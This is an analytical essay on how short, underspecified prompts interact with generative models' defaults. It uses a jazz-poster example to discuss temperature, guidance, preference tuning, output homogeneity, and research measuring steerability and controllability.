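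*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) calls the problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of science. Solutions to a wicked problem can be judged better or worse but not true or false. Nobody can describe such a problem definitively, for a reason that also matters for briefs. What a planner needs to know about the problem depends on the solution under consideration, so a complete description would require knowing all the conceivable solutions first.

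A complete brief for the jazz poster would state every condition on which the organiser will accept or reject a draft. Many of those conditions come to mind only when the organiser sees a draft. The organiser would not think to write "the saxophonist must not look lonely" until a draft showed one who did. Listing every condition beforehand would require imagining every plausible poster and reacting to it, which is already most of the work of designing one. The organiser therefore has to discover some of the conditions by looking at drafts.

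Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think while they work, called design a "reflective conversation with the materials of a design situation". In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), he describes an architecture student, Petra, who cannot fit a school building to a sloping site. Her teacher, Quist, imposes a simple geometry on the slope, draws what follows from it and judges the result. As he draws, a gallery that Petra had treated as a minor feature becomes central to the plan. Petra could not have put this in a brief, because it emerged from the drawing.

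The design researcher Kees Dorst examined whether problem-solving theories like Simon's suit design, since they assume that the task determines the space the designer searches. In *Creativity in the Design Process* (2001), he and Nigel Cross analysed recordings of nine experienced industrial designers who thought aloud while designing a litter system for trains. The designers found some structure in the problem, used it to develop a partial idea, and then reconsidered the problem in light of that idea, a process Dorst and Cross call the *co-evolution* of problem and solution. In *Knowledge and Processes in Design* (1992), Pirolli, who works in Simon's tradition, likewise counts finding and reformulating goals as part of the design task.

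A short brief can be adequate. An organiser who wants last year's poster with a new date can say everything necessary in one line. Even when the brief is incomplete, the organiser can easily discard drafts that don't work. Policy is harder partly because, as Rittel and Webber pointed out, a city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then easily undo it. Being able to try and discard drafts makes it easier to complete the brief along the way, provided that the organiser looks at them and has a chance to respond.

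### A fixed target or a developing one

There is still disagreement about what happens when the organiser sees the lonely saxophonist and objects. The organiser may already have had a disposition to object, which the draft triggered, much as Simon's architect recalls requirements from memory. Or the organiser may have formed the preference in response to the draft and would have formed another in response to a different picture, which is closer to Schön's account.

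The two views lead to different predictions. Suppose the organiser could start from either a photograph of a nightclub or a drawing of paper lanterns. If the organiser ended up wanting the same poster either way, the intent probably existed before the work began. If the two starting points led to different posters that satisfied the organiser equally, the work helped form the intent.

A fixed target makes control easy to define, because each step should bring the output closer to it. It also gives researchers something to measure. Vafa and colleagues showed people a picture to reproduce, and Pranav M R and colleagues hid details from descriptions that already existed, so nobody in either test could benefit from a change of mind. With a fixed target X, a second prompt P₂ cannot increase the average uncertainty that the first one left:

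H(X|P₁,P₂) ≤ H(X|P₁)

If the first draft changes the organiser's wish from X₁ to X₂, this guarantee no longer holds. Two prompts may give the system less information about the current wish than one prompt gave about the original. The system also has to work out which earlier instructions still apply, which is a different task from filling in a missing detail.

If users' intent develops as they work, a good system needs more than accuracy. Its early drafts should differ enough to show real alternatives, and users should be able to discard them, combine them or return to an earlier one. Users may also benefit from thinking for a while before they see a draft, so that the first one doesn't set the direction. The designers in Peng's research had different ideas of control. Some wanted precise control over the input, which is most useful to someone with a definite target. Others wanted control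 over the whole generation process, which matters more to someone still deciding.

Success is also harder to judge when users are still deciding what they want. The earlier limit on how closely a poster can reflect the organiser's wishes, I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;P), assumes that the wishes affect the poster only through the prompt. Once the organiser has seen the poster Y, it can also change their wishes. A one-line prompt may end in a perfect match because the organiser has come to want what the system made. A final satisfaction rating cannot distinguish this from the organiser steering the system well.

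Most jobs involve both kinds of intent. The address and the hour are fixed, and a draft that changes them is wrong. The style of the picture may be open until the organiser sees some options. But the first option depends partly on a random seed. If it happens to show a saxophonist and the organiser builds on that, chance has influenced what the organiser wants as well as what the system makes.

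## How the system fills the gaps

A random seed selects one poster from the many the system could make, but some kinds are much more likely than others. Suppose the jazz prompt leaves room for three styles: a photograph of a nightclub, a painting of paper lanterns, and a design made only of lettering. A newly trained model might produce them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Several later steps can change these probabilities before the organiser sees a draft.

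The starting odds come from the training data. If half the posters with captions like the organiser's prompt are nightclub photographs, the model will make roughly half its jazz posters that way, even if nobody at the company chose nightclubs. The proportions reflect what people published and what the developer collected, which may have little to do with concerts in courtyards.

### Temperature and guidance

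In a language model, the temperature T changes the odds of each possible next token:

p_T(i) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Here p_i is the original probability of token i, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A lower temperature raises every probability to a power greater than one, which shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones. If one token settled the poster's style, a temperature of one third would cube the probabilities to 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. This takes the nightclub from two and a half times as likely as the lettering to almost sixteen times.

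Diffusion models have a different control, called classifier-free guidance. At each step from noise to image, the network estimates the noise in the unfinished picture x_t twice, once with the prompt c and once without it. The program then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates by a factor w:

ε̂ = ε(x_t) + w · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t)]

With w = 1, this is the ordinary estimate for the prompt. A higher w pushes the picture further towards whatever distinguishes images with this prompt from images in general. In terms of odds, guidance aims at roughly this distribution:

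p_w(x | c) ∝ p(x) · [p(x | c) / p(x)]^w

The sign ∝ means the results must still be divided by their total. If the three styles are equally common among images in general, p(x) cancels out, and w = 3 gives the same 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05 as before. But if the nightclub photograph is the most likely style only because such photographs are common among images in general, the ratio in brackets is the same for all three styles, and guidance leaves the probabilities at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Guidance therefore favours the pictures most characteristic of the prompt, which for "jazz" could well mean more pictures with saxophones.

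### Preference tuning

After the first training, developers usually adjust a language model, and often an image model, to produce outputs that people rate highly. People compare pairs of outputs, and their choices determine a reward r for each possible output. The developer then tunes the model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original distribution p₀. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is:

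p*(x | c) ∝ p₀(x | c) · exp(r(x, c) / β)

Unlike a lower temperature, this can change which style is most likely. If raters score the lantern painting one point above the other two and β is 1, its probability is multiplied by about 2.7 before renormalisation. It ends up at 0.54, with the other two at 0.33 and 0.13, so the lanterns become the default. If raters like all three equally, the probabilities stay the same.

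In practice, raters may favour whatever seems familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias* and propose it as a cause of mode collapse, in which a model keeps returning to a few outputs although many would do. Their model of the reward adds a bonus for outputs that the original model already found likely:

r(x, c) = r_true(x, c) + α · log p₀(x | c)

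The first term is the output's real merit, and α is the strength of the bias. (The full version also has a noise term.) Substituting this into the previous formula gives:

p*(x | c) ∝ p₀(x | c)^γ · exp(r_true(x, c) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes the exponent γ greater than one. If α is twice β and the three posters have equal merit, γ is 3, and the probabilities are once again 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effects compound, so a temperature of one half doubles the exponent to six and raises the nightclub poster's probability to about 95 per cent.

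To look for the bias in real ratings, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset called HelpSteer. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful, and the fitted α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure predictability. This is good evidence that α is positive in that dataset, but it doesn't establish how much a given model sharpens its odds, which also depends on β. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so some of the apparent preference for typical text may be a preference for clear writing.

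### Instructions the user never sees

The model may receive more than the organiser typed. Many products put a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer, ahead of the user's words. A product can also pass the prompt to a language model that rewrites it in more detail before the image model receives it. If q(c′ | c) is the probability that the rewriter turns prompt c into c′, the odds of each output become an average over the rewritten versions:

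p(x | c) = Σ q(c′ | c) · p(x | c′)

If the rewriter turns "warm and inviting" into "amber light, a saxophonist in silhouette, vintage texture" nine times out of ten, it sets most of the defaults, even if the image model would have produced more variety by itself. A rewriter that chose a different setting each time would increase the variety. Either way, the rewriter has no information about this organiser beyond the original sentence. An organiser who never sees the longer prompt may also think the word "warm" caused the amber light and try to fix the wrong thing.

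In web design, Anthropic has added instructions to counter the defaults of its own model, Claude. Its *Frontend Design* page describes a plugin that avoids "generic system fonts, predictable purple gradients, and cookie-cutter components". The plugin activates automatically when a user asks for an interface, so someone who types "Create a dashboard for a music streaming app" gets the extra guidance without writing it. A published copy of the instructions, *frontend design*, lists typefaces to avoid, including Arial, Inter and Roboto.

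*Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, an unofficial account of Anthropic's design tool, describes a system prompt with a similar list of clichés and a fallback for users who specify no style: Helvetica, slightly tinted whites and blacks, and at most two accent colours. A ban on one default usually needs another default to replace it. If a developer only bans the nightclub photograph, the probability of the lanterns rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and that of the lettering from 0.2 to 0.4, so the lanterns become the most likely choice. The account's list of overused typefaces includes Fraunces, a fairly distinctive serif, which suggests that a distinctive choice can become a cliché too.

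### How similar the results are

Sharpened odds should produce similar outputs, and there is a good deal of evidence that they do in writing. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno gave four current models five variants of "Write a story", about as short as a creative prompt can be, and collected 20,000 stories. Of these, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of just 11 words, among them "Elias", "keeper" and "clockmaker". A little over half mentioned a lighthouse. The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary novels. The models were mostly small, chosen to keep costs down, but Hamilton and Mimno report that larger models in the same families behave similarly.

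They then searched the training data of OLMo 3, the one model of the four whose developer publishes its data. The 11 words were rare in the web text used for initial training. They were more common in the fiction used for later tuning, but only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories contained any of them. The share of stories with at least one of the words was 3.0 per cent in the examples that the model learned to imitate, 8.0 per cent in the preference data and 10.9 per cent in the final stage of reinforcement learning.

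A default need not be common in the data. Under the preference-tuning formula, a reward advantage of a little over five times β is enough to raise a type of story from 4 per cent to 88 per cent. Typicality bias by itself is a weaker explanation, because it strengthens whatever was already likely, and Elias was not a common name in any of the data. Hamilton and Mimno suspect, but have not tested, that tuning steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave gentle stories about lighthouse keepers as a safe choice.

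Models from different companies also give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings using cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model, asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

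Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) have since challenged how much these numbers show, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and found an average similarity within models of 0.805, in line with the original result. But they also found that answers to the same prompt score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic, length and tone. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains, though much less than the original comparison with answers to unrelated prompts suggested. Jiang and colleagues say in the current version of their paper that this comparison is not a matched baseline.

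The re-analysis also corrected the original paper's description of the metaphors as two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. A language model labelled the new answers and found a river in 80.5 per cent of them, while weavers were only one of many minor alternatives. Rivers appeared in 90.2 per cent of answers from 43 of the original study's models. "Time" was also among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so it is a poor guide to open-ended writing in general.

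People have described time as a river since Heraclitus, but there is still no good comparison between their metaphors and the models'. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. It is therefore unclear whether the models use a narrower range of metaphors than people do or just copy human habits.

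Rewording the prompt shifts the default somewhat. When the prompt described the model as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But more answers could not be classified, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

Turning up the temperature may do less than users expect. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which every option should have been equally likely. More than 94 per cent of calls returned the same option. On some prompts, the favoured option's score was more than 14 natural-log units above its rival's, or odds of about 1.2 million to one. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves that gap but still leaves odds of about 1,100 to one. The paper traces the problem to the tuning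 that teaches models to follow instructions.

Other work also points to the later stages of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu, which found that training on example answers preserved diversity, whereas preference optimisation reduced it. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that em dash use varies widely between companies' models, and attributed this to tuning decisions. But tuning doesn't always narrow a model's range. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models, on some datasets, are more varied than the human texts they should match.

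Users also contribute to the sameness, at least in images. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2024) argue in *Patterns of Creativity* that prompting guides have encouraged people to reuse the same templates, with stock phrases such as "highly detailed" and "8k". Some of the similarity between AI images may therefore come from similar prompts.

### Why repeated attempts may not reveal the gap

Running a prompt several times can show that it left a choice open, as with the courtyard drawing among the nightclub photographs. But if all the posters look alike, that may only reflect a strong default. A style with a probability of 0.2 has about an 11 per cent chance of not appearing in ten independent attempts. Once cubing has reduced its probability to 0.05, that chance rises to about 60 per cent.

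Programming is a good place to test this because researchers can run two programs and compare what they do. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) uses MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. One task is to write a function that returns the largest value in a list that mixes text with different kinds of numbers. The description doesn't say which values should count. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote functions that returned the largest number of any kind, but the hidden tests required the largest whole number.

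The experiment used versions of 378 MBPP tasks that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Three models each wrote ten programs per description at a temperature of 0.8. All ten programs behaved identically on the tests for 50.3 to 73.0 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. Richter and Papadakis call this *semantic collapse*. With 25 programs per task, it still affected 23.8 to 61.6 per cent of the tasks.

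Agreement is harmless when the samples follow the intended reading, but in 23 to 55 per cent of the flawed tasks, all ten programs agreed and were wrong, compared with about one in ten for the original descriptions. The programs varied more on average when the description was flawed, so disagreement is still a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence that a prompt is complete. To be 95 per cent confident that other readings have a combined probability below 1 per cent, a user would need about 300 matching samples, which is more than most people will generate to check a prompt.

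The percentages come from short programs with deliberately damaged descriptions, so they do not apply to posters. Differences between posters can also hide a collapse. Ten drafts may have different colours and saxophonists but all be set in a nightclub, and an organiser comparing the saxophonists may not think of using a courtyard instead.

### What defaults are good for

Without defaults, every short prompt would get a random answer or a long questionnaire. Sharp odds can also help the average user. Suppose the original odds of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 also describe what organisers want. A system that draws styles at those odds gives 38 per cent of organisers the right style on the first attempt. The cubed odds raise that to about 45 per cent, and always choosing the nightclub style would raise it to 50 per cent. But sharper odds make it harder for organisers with less common preferences to get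 what they want. An organiser who wants lettering alone needs five attempts on average at the original odds and twenty at the cubed ones. If thousands of organisers use the same system, a more polished version of the oatmeal problem appears, as the neighbourhood's noticeboards fill up with nightclub-style posters even though half of the organisers wanted something else.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how often models meet requirements by default when a prompt leaves them out. They collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated some of the requirements and omitted the rest. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the model met an omitted requirement at least 98 per cent of the time.

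The defaults were best where most people want the same thing. The figure was 70.7 per cent for requirements about format, such as beginning with a summary, but only 22.9 per cent for requirements that apply in certain situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Without being told, the system will probably make the headline the largest text on the jazz poster, but it is less likely to include where the concert will move if it rains.

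Relying on defaults also makes the results depend on a particular version of the model. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. An update had a 5.9 per cent chance of reducing performance on an unstated requirement by more than 20 per cent, almost twice the chance for a stated one. After one minor update, GPT-4o became 48 per cent less likely to produce easily skimmed text from the same prompts. These models are now old, but the risk applies to anyone who reuses a prompt. An organiser who liked last year's posters may type the same sentence this year and get posters in a different style.

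Stating every requirement in the prompt leaves fewer gaps for the system to fill, but Yang and colleagues found that models followed each requirement less reliably as the researchers added more, with accuracy falling by as much as 19 per cent. Many additions are also unnecessary, since models still met 65.2 per cent of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts when the researchers left them out.

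Extra detail can even lead a model to the wrong answer. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on programming tasks altered with less precise wording, a deleted constraint or added formatting errors. On HumanEval, whose tasks have short descriptions, the changes fixed 40 programs for every 100 they broke. On LiveCodeBench, whose longer descriptions repeat much of the information in examples and notes, they fixed 99 for every 100 they broke.

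One LiveCodeBench task asks for the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network. The original description gives a maximum road length and includes a warning about very large numbers. With that limit in the prompt, a model subtracted the longest single road rather than the longest route, and got 14 instead of 11. It solved the task once the researchers removed the limit. Akli and colleagues think the limit led the model to use a familiar but wrong method. They inferred this from the code and did not test what happened inside the model, but results on 69 tasks improved consistently across several models when the prompt became vaguer.

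A similar mistake could happen with the poster. An organiser who wants people to feel welcome might add "like a classic jazz club" to explain the mood. The phrase is accurate about the mood, but it also makes the system more likely to produce a nightclub photograph and less likely to show a courtyard.

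## Measuring whether users can get what a system can make

If an organiser keeps getting nightclub photographs, the system may be unable to produce an image of a courtyard, or none of the prompts so far may have led to one. A more capable model would help in the first case, but in the second the organiser needs a better way to direct the model they have. Vafa and colleagues developed a way to measure the second problem separately from the first, and Cheng and colleagues developed a way to estimate which outputs a given set of inputs can reach.

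### Splitting the shortfall

Suppose the organiser's reward function r scores every possible poster. Write X for the set of all possible posters and S for the *producible set*, which contains the posters that the model can make. Let h be the poster that the organiser actually ends up with. The organiser's shortfall is the difference between the best score in X and the score of h. Adding and subtracting the best score in S splits it into two parts:

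max_X r − r(h) = [max_X r − max_S r] + [max_S r − r(h)]

The first bracket is the *producibility gap*, the loss that even a perfect user would face because the model cannot make the ideal poster. The second is the *steerability gap*, the loss from not getting the best poster the model can make. Neither can be negative, because S is part of X and h is part of S. If the ideal poster scores 10, the model's best possible poster scores 9 and the organiser gets one that scores 5, the producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4, so a model that could make better posters would do little for this organiser.

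A developer can close either gap while widening the other. For example, a program that always returns the same poster has no steerability gap, because no user can do better or worse with it, but it has a large producibility gap for nearly everyone.

### Asking people to copy a picture

Measuring the steerability gap directly would require knowing the organiser's reward function and then searching everything the model can make for the best match. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems with their reproduction task, in which the goal is a picture g that the model itself has made. The reward for any picture x is then its closeness to g:

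r(x) = −d(g, x)

Here d is the distance between two pictures as other people judge it. Only a perfect copy earns the highest possible reward, which is zero. Since the model has already made g, that reward is available within S, so the producibility gap is zero. The whole distance between g and the participant's picture therefore counts as a steerability gap.

The study covered ten image models released between 2022 and 2024, including two versions of DALL-E and four of Stable Diffusion. The researchers created 554 goal images by giving each model captions drawn at random from a public dataset, then divided the images among 277 paid participants. Each participant had five attempts per image and could see the latest result before revising the prompt. Separate judges then compared each of the 2,770 resulting pictures with its goal image.

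The judges imagined wanting the goal image and receiving the participant's picture instead. They rated 60 per cent of the pictures unsatisfactory. They would have been very dissatisfied with 27 per cent and very satisfied with only 10 per cent. These figures include first attempts as well as last ones, so they describe the whole process and not just the final results.

### Whether revising the prompt helped

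The judges also compared each participant's fifth picture with the first and found the fifth closer to the goal 62 per cent of the time. A figure of 50 per cent would mean that four rounds of revision had not improved the pictures overall. The results ranged from 74 per cent for the model Photon-flash to 51 per cent, indistinguishable from chance, for Stable Diffusion 3 Large.

Participants' best attempts scored 23 per cent higher on average than their first attempts on DreamSim, a neural network's estimate of how similar two images look to people. But some of that gain would appear even if nobody learned anything. If five scores differ only by luck and follow a bell curve, the highest will exceed the first by about 1.2 standard deviations on average.

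To find out how much of the improvement depended on a person seeing the goal, Vafa and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o the first prompt from each of 100 sessions and had it write four more detailed variations. They did not show it the goal or any of the pictures. The best of the resulting pictures achieved 52 per cent of the improvement that participants had made in their four revisions. With 20 variations, the figure rose to 87 per cent.

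GPT-4o writes fluent descriptions, and the instruction to add detail may have suited these models whatever the goal was, so the 52 per cent should not be attributed entirely to luck. A cleaner comparison would also rerun the first prompt unchanged, because a new seed alone can bring a picture closer. The experiment does show that a program that had not seen people's results could achieve much of what they gained by studying them. For someone with a definite picture in mind, generating a batch of variations and picking the closest may be nearly as good as careful rewording, and quicker.

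In a further survey, letting participants choose the seed made little difference. Those who could keep a seed that seemed to suit the goal or try another had an average similarity score of 0.674, against 0.672 for those who could not choose. Participants did come closer to their goals when one version of Stable Diffusion could use only one, two or three seeds instead of the usual 4.3 billion. But the restricted versions were worse at matching pictures from other companies' models, so steerability improved while producibility fell. The two do not always conflict, since people steered DALL-E 3 at least as well as the less capable DALL-E 2.

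The steerability gap can widen when a prompt leaves things out or when a model disregards what the prompt states. The judges found that the share of prompts that described the goal better than the resulting picture did rose from the 54 per cent already mentioned to 62 per cent by the fifth attempt. People's descriptions apparently moved towards the goal faster than the pictures did, which suggests that the models' handling of the text is part of the problem.

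### The same test with headlines

A smaller study applied the method to writing. The researchers had five language models rewrite news headlines in a particular style. They showed the results to 62 participants, who had to get the same model to turn the original headline into the rewritten one. Participants could not use any word that appeared only in the rewritten headline, so they could not just tell the model to repeat it.

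One original headline was "What James Gandolfini's Son Learned Last Night", and the goal was "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". A participant asked for something more like a sceptical scientific article and received "Recent Analysis Suggests Novel Patterns in Gandolfini Heir's Artistic Evolution: A Critical Examination", which is fairly close to the goal. The participant then added instructions at each attempt, but the fifth headline, "A New Voice in Artistic Lineage: Michael Gandolfini Explores Depths of Character", had lost the academic tone altogether.

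Across 118 goal headlines, judges were very satisfied with about one result in six. They preferred the last headline to the first 47 per cent of the time, so revision had no measurable benefit. The ban on the goal's own words makes the test harder than ordinary writing, where someone who wants the phrase "critical analysis" can type it. The test resembles the position of a writer who knows the tone they want but has no name for it.

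### What a set of inputs can reach

The reproduction test depends on the skill of its participants. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng and colleagues leave people out and probe the conversation itself, which they call a *dialogue process*. With x₀ for the opening prompt, u for the user's input at each turn, φ for the model and h for the rule that measures its output, the process is:

x_t = φ(x₀, …, x_{t−1}; u₀, …, u_{t−1}),  y_t = h(x_t)

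The *reachable set* R(x₀, t) contains the values of y that can be reached from the opening x₀ in t turns, and the *controllable set* contains the values that can be reached in t turns from every opening. For a continuous measure, the definition has to allow a margin of error γ, because a finite prompt can only select from a countable list of results.

Requiring success from every opening is strict, so the paper also defines a relaxed version. A value belongs to the *α-controllable set* if it can be reached from at least a proportion 1 − α of openings. In the paper's example, a conversation opens with nothing, "Hi", "Hello" or "Hey", and the user then asks for a sentence of some length from one to ten. Suppose that lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from exactly three of the four openings, though not necessarily the same three, and the other lengths from fewer. No length passes the strict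 test, which requires all four openings. With α set to 0.25, one failure in four is acceptable, so the α-controllable set is {2, 3, 5, 8}, or 40 per cent of the lengths the user might request.

Nobody can try every possible input, so Cheng and colleagues worked out how many random ones are enough. Divide the possible values into N bands, and ignore any band that a random input hits with probability below p. A band that is not ignored escapes m independent tries with probability at most (1 − p)^m. The chance that at least one of the N bands escapes is then at most N(1 − p)^m. Keeping this below a chosen risk δ requires

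m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and m must also be at least N, since each try hits only one band. With ten bands and both p and δ at 0.05, 104 tries are enough. The bound needs no knowledge of how the model works. When the researchers checked it on a real model, about 40 tries turned out to be sufficient, so it errs on the side of caution.

A similar argument gives the number of openings. A value that fewer than 1 − α of openings can reach will pass k random checks with probability below (1 − α)^k. To keep the expected error below ε, with a risk of at most δ′ of failing to do so, the test needs

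k ≥ log(εδ′) / log(1 − α)

openings. The paper sets α at 0.1 and allows an overall risk of 5 per cent. Splitting that risk evenly between the two kinds of sampling, ten bands call for 64 openings with 198 conversations each, or about 12,700 conversations for one property of one model.

The procedure combines results too strictly, keeping a value only if it turned up for every opening sampled. In the sentence-length example, it would eventually discard all four lengths, although the relaxed definition accepts them. A value that 90 per cent of openings can reach has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving 64 openings. The paper claims in a footnote that the estimate never omits a value that belongs in the relaxed set, but its own example contradicts this. The guarantee covers only values that the procedure wrongly includes. A finding that a model is fully controllable is therefore well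 supported, but a score may be low because the procedure discarded values that most openings can reach.

### Formality, counting, position and colour

Cheng and colleagues tested SmolLM3, Qwen3 and Gemma3, small language models with three or four billion parameters each. They asked each model for a very short story at a specified level of formality between 0 and 100 per cent, and a separate neural network scored the result. If the score didn't match the request, an automatic reply gave both figures and asked for another try, up to five turns in total.

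When the request included no examples, none of the models was fully controllable, and all leaned towards formal language. Given five sample stories with their scores, Qwen3 and Gemma3 covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3 did not. Even the successful models tended to overshoot. Asked for 96.31 per cent formality, Qwen3 produced "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64. When told that this was too formal, it changed "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", and finally back to "at once". A reader would hardly notice a difference of three points, but the exchange shows that exact feedback does not always produce a correction of the right size.

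A model's success on one property did not reliably predict its success on another. Gemma3 covered 80 per cent of the range when asked for text of one to ten characters, but could not fully control whether a number was odd or even. Qwen3 controlled odd and even perfectly but covered only 7 per cent of the range for average word length. On that task it often produced stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox, much as an image model defaults to the saxophone.

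Coverage of the formality range increased steadily with model size across versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy improved most among the smallest models and then levelled off. The largest model missed the requested formality by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for random answers to random requests.

The image tests began from a blank opening, so they measured what is reachable from one starting point. In one test, the prompts specified a white background with zero to twenty objects of a given kind, across 80 kinds. The best model, FLUX-s, produced more objects when asked for more, but its typical error was about three and a half objects. A request for five musicians might produce two or eight. In another test, the prompts specified one of the corners or the centre as the position for an object. The models favoured the centre regardless of the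 prompt. FLUX-s could place objects in all five positions, but not reliably in the one requested.

When the prompts specified a percentage of saturation, FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, produced pictures across the entire range from grey to vivid. But the correlation between the saturation requested and the saturation delivered was below 0.1. Cheng and colleagues describe the models as "theoretically controllable" in the caption to these results, but call saturation "not controllable" in the main text. Both descriptions are reasonable because a user could get any level of colour by typing some number, which meets the formal definition of controllability, but that number bears almost no relation to the level. Someone who wants muted colours might have to ask for 80 per cent, and has no way of knowing that. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues report accuracy and correlation alongside coverage.

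### How closely the tests resemble real use

Copying a picture allows less variation than most creative work. A participant in the reproduction test loses marks for putting the double bass on the left instead of the right, but a jazz organiser would accept either version and thousands of other posters. The test also uses only text prompts, whereas users of current products can mark a region to change or supply a reference picture. In Vafa and colleagues' follow-up, people who chose among suggested variations made more progress than people who rewrote their prompts.

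In another respect, the test is too easy, because participants had the finished goal on the screen, could describe it part by part, and could see exactly how each attempt differed from it. People who work out what they want as they go have no such target. The decomposition itself assumes a fixed target.

These two differences from ordinary use affect the result in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the 60 per cent figure cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary users are disappointed. The comparison of first and fifth attempts is more reliable, because the same judges applied the same standard to both. If people who can see their target make so little progress by rewording their prompts, people with a vaguer target are unlikely to progress more efficiently, though they may be content to stop sooner.

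*GenCtrl* has a different limitation. Its definitions cover everything a user could type, but its experiments drew inputs from a few fixed templates. The researchers checked by hand that some prompt does produce each requested level of formality. When they report that a model is not controllable, they mean that their standard requests and replies did not produce the requested outputs. They acknowledge that the guarantees do not carry over to a different set of inputs. The measuring tools also make mistakes. If the object detector misses a trumpet in an image, the error is counted as the image model's failure.

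The method is also practical only for one or two properties at a time, because it needs at least one sample for each combination it checks. The rough model of the jazz poster used earlier has forty decisions with eight options each, which gives about 10³⁶ combinations. The method can therefore show whether an organiser can control the number of musicians, but not whether they can control the poster as a whole.

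### Whether newer systems are easier to direct

Image models have improved much since these studies chose theirs. According to *LLaDA-Image* (2026), scores on two older tests of prompt-following, GenEval and DPG-Bench, are now so close to the maximum that small differences mean little, and the rankings can disagree with people's preferences. In *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) write that leading models "have largely saturated basic prompt following". On their own benchmark, designed with professional artists, the best of 18 models, OpenAI's GPT Image 2, scored about 65 out of 100. The researchers work for Alibaba, whose own model came fifth.

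Current systems still fail at most harder requests. For *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) assembled 801 prompts that they expected to be difficult, with results that a program could check. One asks for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, and another for 23 dice that add up to 131. A picture passes only if it meets every condition. The best image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, passed 23.9 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 passed 14.9 per cent. Three models from Vafa and colleagues' study passed between 1.0 and 3.5 per cent of the time. Hu and colleagues stress that these scores do not represent performance on easy prompts. The checking seems sound, since it agreed with human judges on 95.3 per cent of the questions they both answered.

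Part of the experiment effectively tests steerability. The researchers had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts before they were sent to GPT-Image-2.5, and left the image model unchanged.

| Type of task | Original prompts (% passed) | Rewritten prompts (% passed) |
|---|---|---|
| Working out something the prompt only implies | 6.5 | 55.8 |
| Text within the picture | 30.4 | 62.2 |
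| Quantities and exact measures | 13.2 | 24.3 |
| Space and perspective | 18.4 | 12.5 |
| All nine types | 14.9 | 33.0 |

The image model could evidently make many pictures that the original wording failed to obtain. In terms of the decomposition, the gain of 18 percentage points from better wording is a minimum estimate of the steerability gap, because a still better prompt might have gained more. The quality of the rewriting also mattered, since a program built to improve prompts brought almost no gain. The pass rate for space and perspective fell.

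The original prompts in this test contained all the information needed to determine the answer. A rewriter can work out that sixteen sixes and seven fives add up to 131, and then ask for those dice. Rewriting can therefore make up for a model's difficulty in interpreting a complete request, but it cannot supply details the user left out, such as the jazz organiser's courtyard.

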